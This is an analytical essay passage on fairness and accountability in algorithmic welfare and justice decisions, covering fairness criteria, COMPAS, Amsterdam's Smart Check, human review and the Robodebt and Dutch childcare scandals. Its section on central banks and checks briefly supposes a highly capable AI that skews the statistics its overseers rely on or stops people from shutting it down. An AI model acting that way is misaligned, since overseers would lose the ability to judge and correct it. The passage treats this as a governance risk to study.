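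Medical decisions also involve need, which these games leave out. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 cases with two defensible options. When one option represented justice, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than any competing value. They favoured what the study calls equal distribution of resources over giving priority to the sickest. But the study's definition of equality concerns whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of the budget. A model that refuses such a therapy may be controlling costs rather than treating patients equally.

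The choices also depended on who made the final decision. For OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. That would raise a share of 30% to about 71%. The cases also differed in other ways, so the decision-maker's identity may not account for the whole effect. Nearly all the cases about justice involved committees, so it is impossible to tell whether the models would still prefer justice in other settings.

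A ministry that knows how much inequality it will accept could try to give a model the same attitude. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a numerical scale where negative values mean a preference for inequality. Models followed extreme instructions closely, but a target of −0.5 produced an average of −0.27 in games and −0.34 when researchers asked about preferences directly. If moderate aversion to inequality is equally hard to produce, words would be a poor way to set a parameter like ε in the Atkinson formula.

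A ministry could instead use a language model to interpret people's circumstances and a conventional algorithm to calculate the allocation, as Cookson and colleagues suggest. In the benefits agency, the model might read an applicant's letter and estimate the probability that a deposit was a loan. A fixed rule would then compare the applicant's chance of being eligible with c/(c + d). This would make the weight on each error visible and keep the model from changing it. The ministry would still have to choose the weights and check the model's estimates.

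## Fair decisions about individuals and what they add up to

A benefits agency that applies one threshold to every applicant can still make most of its mistakes against one group. Researchers have argued about how to measure this since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct because they used different standards of fairness.

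### Three statistical criteria

Suppose a system flags applicants who seem ineligible for a grant and clears everyone else. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines several criteria for judging such a system, three of which matter most here. In the formulas, P(flagged | eligible, group 1) means the share of eligible people in group 1 whom the system flags.

- Equal selection rates: the system flags the same share of each group, so P(flagged | group 1) = P(flagged | group 2).
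- Equal error rates: eligible people run the same risk of a wrongful flag in both groups, so P(flagged | eligible, group 1) = P(flagged | eligible, group 2). Ineligible people also have the same chance of slipping through, so P(cleared | ineligible, group 1) = P(cleared | ineligible, group 2).
- Scores that mean the same in every group: among people with a given score s, the same share turns out to be ineligible, so P(ineligible | score s, group 1) = P(ineligible | score s, group 2).

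Researchers call the last criterion calibration. A related criterion, predictive parity, applies only to the flag. It requires that P(ineligible | flagged, group 1) = P(ineligible | flagged, group 2). A calibrated score can still fail it, because the flagged people in one group may have higher scores on average than those in the other. ProPublica complained about COMPAS's error rates, while the company defended COMPAS by citing predictive parity.

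### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 ineligible people in the first and 20 in the second. In each group, the system flags 80% of the ineligible people, and 80% of the people it flags are ineligible.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Ineligible people among them | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Ineligible people missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
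| Eligible people wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an eligible person in the first group is four times as likely to get one.

This follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is ineligible (its base rate), c the share of ineligible people the system catches, and v the share of flagged people who are ineligible. The system correctly flags a fraction pc of the group. For every v correct flags there are 1 − v wrong ones, so it wrongly flags pc(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the eligible share, 1 − p, gives the risk that an eligible person gets a flag:

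f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

If c and v are the same in both groups but p differs, f must also differ, unless the system makes no wrongful flags or catches nobody.

The agency could change the system so that, in each group, it wrongly flags 10% of eligible people and still catches 80% of ineligible people. It would then flag 45 people in the first group, 5 of them wrongly, and 24 in the second, 8 of them wrongly. The error rates would be equal, but 11% of flags would be wrong in the first group and 33% in the second. Equalizing selection rates would cause errors even if the system could identify every ineligible person. If it had to flag 35 people in each group, it would miss at least 15 ineligible people in the first and wrongly flag at least 15 eligible people in the second.

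The original system doesn't satisfy full calibration either, because 20% of the people it clears in the first group are ineligible, compared with 5% in the second. To make clearances as well as flags equally reliable across the groups, it could flag 60 people in the first group, 12 of them wrongly. Eligible people's risk of being flagged in that group would rise to 24%, and the system would miss only 4% of the ineligible people there, compared with 20% in the second group.

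Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores that estimate probabilities. Instead of equal error rates, they require that eligible people have the same average score in both groups, and that ineligible people do too. A calibrated score can meet this requirement only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting all the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human officials doesn't avoid it. A more capable AI would reduce the conflict by making fewer mistakes, but selection rates would still differ, because even a perfect system would flag 50 people in one group and 20 in the other.

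In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, Chouldechova gives base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If COMPAS had been equally reliable for both groups and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, the formula implies that wrongful high-risk ratings would still have been about 1.6 times as common among Black defendants. But the data include only offences the police learned of. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates results from unequal treatment, and testing for any of the criteria would not reveal this.

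### Which criterion expresses fairness

Philosophers disagree about which of these criteria matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the disagreement to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The principle supports both sides, because two people can be alike in having the same score or in both being eligible.

Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only proposed statistical criterion that fairness requires. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for women and a 40% risk for men, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's sex. Lily Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A score can be calibrated for men and women, and for Black and white people, and still indicate a different risk for Black women over fifty. Only a perfectly accurate system is calibrated for every possible group,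 so calibration for a few groups can't ensure that a score is the same evidence for everyone.

Other philosophers start from the harm that errors do. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King compare the number of wrongful flags with the number of missed cases in each group. A decision-maker who tolerates many wrongful flags per missed case in one group, and few in another, may care less about the first group. The benefits system passes this test because the ratio is one to one in both groups (10 to 10 and 4 to 4), although an eligible person's risk of being wrongly flagged is four times as high in one of them. Deborah Hellman treats an unequal ratio only as a warning sign, because the ratio also depends on base rates. Robert Long would set different thresholds where mistakes harm one group more. This amounts to giving wrongful refusals more weight when the agency sets its payment threshold for people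 without savings.

How the score is used also matters. If a flag led to extra help instead of an investigation, the eligible people in the first group would have the advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that any formula can show that a system is fair without information about what happens to the people it flags.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that statistical criteria can at best alert people to a discriminatory institution, and shouldn't be treated as requirements that a system must satisfy. If COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still have objected to jailing defendants for crimes they were only predicted to commit, or to scores they couldn't challenge. Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, goes further, arguing from Rawls that justice requires treating people as free, which a system that treats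 them as predictable can't do. That seems too strong, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because they will probably flee is also relying on a prediction, even without software. Schultz's argument works better as a reason to limit which decisions depend on predictions.

### Whether calling an algorithm biased presupposes a theory of justice

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The difference disappears when comparing applicants with similar income, assets, education and credit history. Minority applicants do worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work, so they are less likely to repay. The algorithm predicts this accurately, and its decisions widen the wealth gap. Whether the algorithm is biased depends on whether a bank acts wrongly when it passes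 on an injustice that others caused.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* then considers software that screens for a diabetic eye disease. Human graders detect 90% of serious cases. The software detects 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would reject it because it creates a gap, and a moderate one would regret the gap but accept it. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could welcome the software, since even the group it serves less well gains. On a sufficiency view, 97% may be enough. If the software detected only 89% in the first group, those patients would have grounds for complaint on all of these views, because they would get worse care than before.

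The paper concludes that activists and regulators should call an algorithm biased only when no reasonable theory of justice would deny that its use wrongly causes or worsens an unjust inequality. Otherwise, they would be imposing a disputed theory on people who may reasonably reject it. The examples show that people who call an algorithm biased often do assume an unstated theory of justice. But the rule favours whichever theory requires least, which makes it poorly suited to a government, since a government can't avoid acting on some view of justice. A state that runs the bank's algorithm unchanged also imposes a disputed view of justice on the applicants it turns down.

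### Why fair decisions need not lead to equality

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that criteria such as predictive parity allow any inequality that can be justified by "merit". Merit here means whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity for an employer or the risk of reoffending for a court. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired everyone whose productivity exceeded their wage, its decisions would be fair by these criteria. These criteria leave out why some people are more productive, which would matter to a luck egalitarian.

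In a rough version of one of their examples, an employer has room to hire everyone in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 60 people are productive, and in the second 80 are. The employer can't tell which people are productive, but workers are profitable on average, so it hires all 200. This violates predictive parity, because 60% of the people hired from the first group are productive, compared with 80% from the second. Better software then identifies every productive worker, and the employer keeps those 140 and dismisses the other 60. The decisions now satisfy predictive parity, because all the remaining workers in both groups are productive.

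The criteria also leave out what people have outside the decision. Suppose two members of an advantaged group start with 1 unit each and two members of a disadvantaged group start with nothing. A job is worth 1 unit, and one person in each group is qualified. If the employer gets a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group, it hires both members of that group and the qualified person from the other group. The four people end up with 1, 1, 1 and 2 units. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only the two qualified people. This satisfies predictive parity, but the four end up with 0, 1, 1 and 2 units. The Gini coefficient is 0.15 with the subsidy and about 0.38 without it.

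Kasy and Abebe also estimated how different risk scores would affect jail time in the COMPAS data. They compared the actual scores with an adjusted version that lowered each Black defendant's score by one point on the ten-point scale and raised each white defendant's by one.

| Scores | Reoffending among high-risk defendants (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
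| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 | 12 |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 | 24 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 | 23 |

The actual scores come closer to predictive parity than the adjusted ones, but the racial gap in jail time is about twice as large under the actual scores. Perfect prediction achieves parity but barely narrows that gap, and it makes jail time more unequal across all defendants. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, differences in scores were unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. They also leave out the crimes that longer jail terms might prevent, which a court would have to weigh.

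*From fair predictions to just decisions* (Kuppler et al., 2022) distinguishes the fairness of a prediction from the justice of the decision based on it. For a prediction to be fair, its errors should not depend systematically on a person's characteristics. Whether the decision is just depends on the rule that turns predictions into decisions, which might follow equality, need, desert or efficiency. For example, an employment agency with 100 training places could fairly estimate how long each jobseeker will stay unemployed, then choose those with the worst prospects, choose those who would gain most from training, or hold a lottery. A decision can also be just but rest on an unfair prediction, as when a bank reasonably lends to the people most likely to repay but underestimates women's chances of repaying.

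The separation helps an official see that a better forecast will not settle who should get the places. But it is less complete than the paper suggests, because someone has to choose what to predict. That choice can favour some people over others, as it did when American hospitals' software predicted costs instead of illness.

Inequality can also build up when many decisions depend on the same system. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same creditworthy person is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, it is one in ten. The error rate at each lender is the same in both cases and could be equal for every racial group. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such exclusion from an important opportunity is a moral problem even when the model's mistake is arbitrary. This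 exclusion would be a particular risk in a society governed by one AI, which might use a single assessment of a person for loans, housing and jobs.

### When parity rules make people worse off

A government could respond by requiring equal results between groups in each decision. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, warn that popular fairness constraints often harm people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. Whether a constraint causes such harm depends on how the decision-maker meets it.

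The benefits agency wrongly flags 20% of eligible people in one group and 5% in the other. If a law requires only that these rates be equal, the agency can comply by wrongly flagging 12 more people in the second group, which helps nobody in the first. This is called levelling down, and a rule permits it if it limits the gap between error rates but not the rates themselves.

An example from Kasy and Abebe shows that dismissing workers can be the most profitable way to comply with a fairness rule. Four workers in one group would produce 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four in another would produce 1, 1, 2 and 2. Hiring someone costs 0.7, so the employer hires everyone except the person who would produce nothing. Average output is then 2 among the three people hired from the first group and 1.5 among the four from the second. If predictive parity becomes compulsory, the employer must make these averages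 equal. It can dismiss the two weakest workers in the second group, which raises that average to 2 and loses 0.6 in profit, or hire the unproductive person in the first group, which lowers that average to 1.5 and loses 0.7. Dismissal loses less, so two people lose their jobs and nobody is hired. If hiring cost 0.6, taking on the extra person would lose less than the dismissals, and the same rule would create a job.

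A rule that gives a disadvantaged group more of something can still harm that group. Lydia Liu and colleagues showed this for credit in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then improves someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A cautious bank might lend only to people with a chance above 80%. If a rule requiring equal lending rates across groups leads the bank to accept people with a 75% chance, their scores rise by about 19 points on average. If it leads the bank to accept people with a 50% chance, their scores fall by 37.5 points on average. The rule therefore does harm when too few people in the group are likely to repay and the bank equalizes the rates by lending to riskier members of that group instead of lending less to the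 other group. Grants don't carry this risk because nobody has to repay them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about most of these problems when it tried to build a fair system. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials determined to avoid discrimination.

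The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and consulted outside experts. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, says that an employee would check every flag and that staff would make all final decisions.

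The city judged fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of their whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, had the city run tests on its data, and calculated several measures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
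| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. Even if the model had fully met the city's standard, wrongly flagging 14% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have faced about a 35% risk of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The base rates came from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

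To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where investigators had found problems counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one, and the reverse held for cases without problems. After this, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of both groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and that a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not been checking, had also grown.

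The city tested the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the first version's pattern.

The excess of investigations probably arose because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, which could easily be luck. If it wrongly flagged 30%,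 luck would be a much less plausible explanation.

The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. The city went back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Dropping Smart Check was reasonable because it didn't do its job, but doing so left the city with a biased process that nobody was correcting.

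The Participation Council, a committee that represents Amsterdam's welfare recipients, had opposed the project from the start. In March 2022 it argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members were more concerned that benefits lagged behind the cost of living, which no version of Smart Check could have changed. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system would also make mistakes, and for the same mathematical reasons they would fall unevenly across groups. But a person it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of a visit from an investigator.

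## Whether human institutions can hold the system to account

Smart Check never took over the screening of Amsterdam's welfare applicants, because the city tested it first and the official in charge had the power to cancel it. A national system also needs someone to find out what the software is doing to people and someone with the power to stop it. In a large government these are usually different people, and the person who finds a problem may have no way to make the other act.

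### Delegation when the last agent is a machine

Voters delegate authority to a legislature, which delegates it to an agency and its officials. At each step, the principal knows less about individual cases than its agent does, which is part of the reason for delegating. Principals still keep control because voters can replace legislators, the legislature can summon a minister or amend the law, and the agency can dismiss an official.

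German constitutional law spells out this chain. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an official act that interferes with someone's freedom or property needs a basis in a statute. The person who acts must also hold office through a series of appointments that leads back to parliament. A benefits AI could meet the first requirement if parliament passed a law about it. The second is harder because an AI doesn't hold an office.

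A minister who asks an official why a claim failed will get an answer that the minister can follow and test with further questions. If a language model replaces the official, it will also produce an answer, but that answer may not describe what determined the decision. Changing the supplier can also change the model's values without a vote in parliament. Engel and colleagues gave four language models dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. When this meant pushing someone off a bridge or sacrificing a patient, Claude was very reluctant to do it, while the other three models readily did.

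The risk of losing a job gives an official a reason to be careful, but this doesn't apply to software. Engineers can retrain or delete the system after a mistake, which may prevent the next one but doesn't give anyone a reason to prevent mistakes beforehand. Penalties therefore have to fall on a minister, an agency or a supplier, and each can blame the others.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between a decision-maker and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The decision-maker must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may then face consequences.

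The electronic appeal for South Africa's distress grant didn't allow new evidence and provided little accountability. An agency that publishes a yearly report on its algorithm explains it better, but the report is a check only if someone can question it and act on the answers.

### Central banks and courts as models

Legislatures already delegate to bodies that know more than they do. Many let a central bank set interest rates independently, because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. The bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies before a committee, and politicians can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) matches these controls to Bovens's requirements. The legislature can also change the bank's mandate. Members of parliament can see whether inflation was 2% or 9% even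 if they couldn't run the bank's forecasting model.

Judges are also independent, and in most democracies nobody can dismiss them for an unpopular verdict. No single number measures how well a court performs, so other controls matter more: judges give written reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and the legislature can rewrite the statutes they apply.

An AI that decides benefit claims could work under a similar mandate. Parliament would set by law how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. The AI would then decide cases without interference from ministers, and an inspectorate would publish both error rates. This arrangement would work much less well for an AI that sets taxes, since no statistic measures fairness the way the inflation rate measures price rises. The effects of a tax schedule on outcomes such as poor children's education would also take decades to appear.

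Rost thinks the comparison with central banks fails completely for an AI far more capable than its overseers. Politicians may still be able to replace the governor of a bank that explains itself badly, so one weak control doesn't ruin the others. With such an AI, however, every control depends on the overseers' ability to judge its performance independently. If the AI is too far ahead of them, all the controls weaken together, and it may also be able to influence the statistics they use to judge it.

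That is a serious problem for complex policies, but overseers don't always have to follow an AI's reasoning. An inspector who wants to know whether a bank deposit was a loan can ask the lender. Rost also analyses only a single AI, and accepts that having several systems check one another might change some of the conclusions. A legislature could hire a rival system to look for mistakes, although models trained on similar data may make the same ones.

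### What each check catches and misses

Approval before use can stop a system whose faults show up in a test or in its legal basis, and it is the only check that works before anybody gets hurt. But it can't catch faults that appear later, such as when people learn to game a score or an official changes a threshold. How well it works also depends on who gives the approval, since a ministry that has promised savings from a system is a poor judge of whether to adopt it.

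Individual appeals bring in facts that only the applicant knows, but most people don't appeal. If an agency wrongly refused 1,000 people, most of those refusals would therefore go unchallenged.

| Share who appeal | Share of those appeals that succeed | Refusals reversed | Refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 920 |
| 10% | 100% | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 600 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 | 999 |

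If 1,000 people are wrongly denied money and 10% of them appeal, even a perfect tribunal would leave 900 without the money they are owed. Getting more people to appeal helps more than improving the tribunal, but appealing takes time, confidence and often help from a literate friend, so those who most need the money may be the least likely to try.

Appeals could still help everyone if the agency learned from them. If 80% of appeals succeed, many of the refusals that nobody challenged are probably wrong too, though people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A low success rate is harder to interpret. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the organisations challenging South Africa's grant rules said 99% of appeals failed. That could happen because the original decisions were accurate, or because the appeals only repeated the original check.

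An audit examines the system as a whole. Auditors could pick 400 refusals at random and investigate each one by hand. If 80 were wrong, the error rate among all refusals would probably be between 16% and 24%. This method includes people who never complained, but not people who never applied. Auditors also need a source of facts other than the agency's own database, or they will reproduce its errors. Comparing groups takes a much larger sample. If only 20 of the 400 people refused belonged to an ethnic minority, an error rate of 20% among them would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. When auditors do find a problem, they can usually only recommend changes.

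Courts can strike down a rule for everybody at once, but they act only when someone sues, they can take years, and they mostly ask whether a rule is lawful, which is a lower standard than fairness. They may also lack information. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing if they saw written warnings about its limits. Rost points out that COMPAS was a simple statistical model, and that its developer kept its workings hidden by claiming them as a trade secret.

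The last resort is to switch the system off. This can end any kind of harm, including harm that nobody understands yet, but it may also cause harm. About 8 million people receive the South African grant each month (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). If the government turned off the automated checks overnight, it would have to pay everyone who applied, pay nobody, or find thousands of officials to check applications. Switching off is therefore a practical option only if the agency keeps staff, records and a simpler procedure to fall back on.

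A legislature could also make the system's authority expire unless legislators vote to renew it. Rost compares this to the office of Roman dictator, whose holder had full power in an emergency but for no more than six months. If the legislature does nothing, the system's authority ends, though legislators may come to renew it without reviewing it. With a very capable AI, shutdown would also have to work technically, because a legal power to shut the system down is of little use if the AI can prevent people from using it.

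### Officials as reviewers

The most popular check is to have a person review each decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concluded that most of them rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes without adding their own, which people can't do reliably. Green also argues that these policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting blame to the officials who approve their output. Green would instead require an agency to show evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get the plan approved by the public or its representatives.

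From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. Staff could change the result, but in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz reported that staff did so in only 0.58% of cases. Perhaps the software was nearly always right, but staff also had little time, and they had reason to worry about what their supervisors would think.

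Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants had to decide about teachers' contracts at a school, and saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

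In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whichever adviser gave it. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a greater tendency to follow the algorithm nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but a single experiment can't separate the scandal's influence from other differences between civil servants and the public. Comparing responses to algorithms and experts also can't show that people scrutinise algorithms well, since they may defer too much to both.

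Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score before setting bail, and recommended release without a cash payment for defendants with low or moderate scores. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% did better.

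Reviewers did help in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of possible child neglect. A technical fault gave reviewers the wrong score for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that reviewers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The reviewers didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

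These results suggest that a reviewer is most useful when they have information the software lacks. An official who calls an applicant to ask about a deposit may learn that it was a loan. An official who looks at the same bank total as the software will probably reach the same conclusion.

But gathering new information takes time. Twala records that 14 million people applied for the South African grant in March 2023 and that the agency approved 8.3 million. Spending ten minutes on each of the other 5.7 million would take 950,000 hours, which is a month's work for more than 6,000 officials. At 30 seconds each, about 300 officials could finish in a month, but they would have no time to phone anyone.

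### The case against human checks

Human decisions can depend heavily on who makes them, though people who demand a human decision-maker often assume a careful and impartial one. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The cases no doubt differed, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. A single algorithm would at least have given identical applications the same decision.

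Human error can also do more damage than the software would. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm making New York's bail decisions could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. The estimate involves some guesswork, since nobody could observe what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. But if it is even roughly right, leaving these decisions to judges keeps many people in jail unnecessarily.

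Human review can also bring back unfairness that software had removed. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 10% of eligible people in each of two groups. Officials then reverse 60% of these mistakes in one group and 30% in the other, perhaps because they believe members of the first group more readily. This leaves error rates of 4% and 7%. Someone who cares only about equality between the groups would prefer no review. On a prioritarian or maximin view, review is an improvement because both groups are better off.

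That conclusion depends on what the officials are allowed to do. If they can also overturn approvals, as judges in Kentucky could override a recommendation to release, then prejudiced officials can leave people worse off than the software would have. An agency could limit reviewers to reversing refusals, though it would then make some extra wrongful payments. It could also audit the reviewers by recording every override and comparing them across groups.

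### Three failures compared

Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the South African grant are among the best-documented failures of automated welfare. Hand-coded rules caused much of the harm in all three.

Robodebt, which began in July 2015, was a scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student claimed benefits for half a year without working, then took a job at A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight the student earned nothing. It would then demand repayment unless the student could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

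The Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small mistakes, such as failing to pay a minor part of the childcare bill themselves. It also used a model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the applications the model ranked highest but received no information about why it had ranked them so high.

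| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | South African grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many it harmed | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | Probably millions, but no agreed count |
| Who noticed | Government lawyers in 2014, then recipients and a tribunal member | A lawyer for the parents in 2014, the ombudsman in 2017, then journalists and members of parliament | Applicants, university researchers and campaign groups |
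| How long it took | Over four years from the start | About five years from the first complaints | Over four and a half years since the rules of April 2022, and still unresolved |
| What ended it | A test case in the Federal Court | A change in the highest administrative court's case law, then a parliamentary inquiry | Nothing yet, because the government appealed |

The South African figure is uncertain. The campaign groups cited researchers at the University of Cape Town, who estimated in 2021 that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the rules of April 2022, and Twala reports it as part of the groups' argument, not as a finding. Roberts reports that the groups put the databases' error rate at 33% at the appeal hearing in August 2026.

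None of these harms continued because the software was too complicated to understand. The flaw in Robodebt's averaging takes only basic arithmetic to see, and government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it was probably unlawful. In the Netherlands, a senior lawyer at the tax authority wrote in 2017 that the authority had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. In both cases, the lawyers' superiors went ahead regardless. In Bovens's terms, explanation and judgement were available, but there were no consequences.

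Robodebt also shows how an agency can keep using a rule after losing appeals over it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and he later decided several other cases the same way. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Each ruling bound the government only in that case, and the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, so other recipients had no way to learn of them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful.

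Courts can also be part of the problem. For years the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required parents to repay the full amount, so parents who appealed through the proper channel lost. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had taken too long.

Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the South African case included testimony from 79 people. The Department of Social Development insisted that bank verification was among the most accurate methods available, and the Treasury argued that so large a scheme needed safeguards against fraud. Twala agreed that the risk of fraud was real but concluded that the government was using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. If that is right, the system was doing what the government wanted, and better software would not have helped. Twala declined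 to set a new amount for the grant because budgets are the executive's responsibility.

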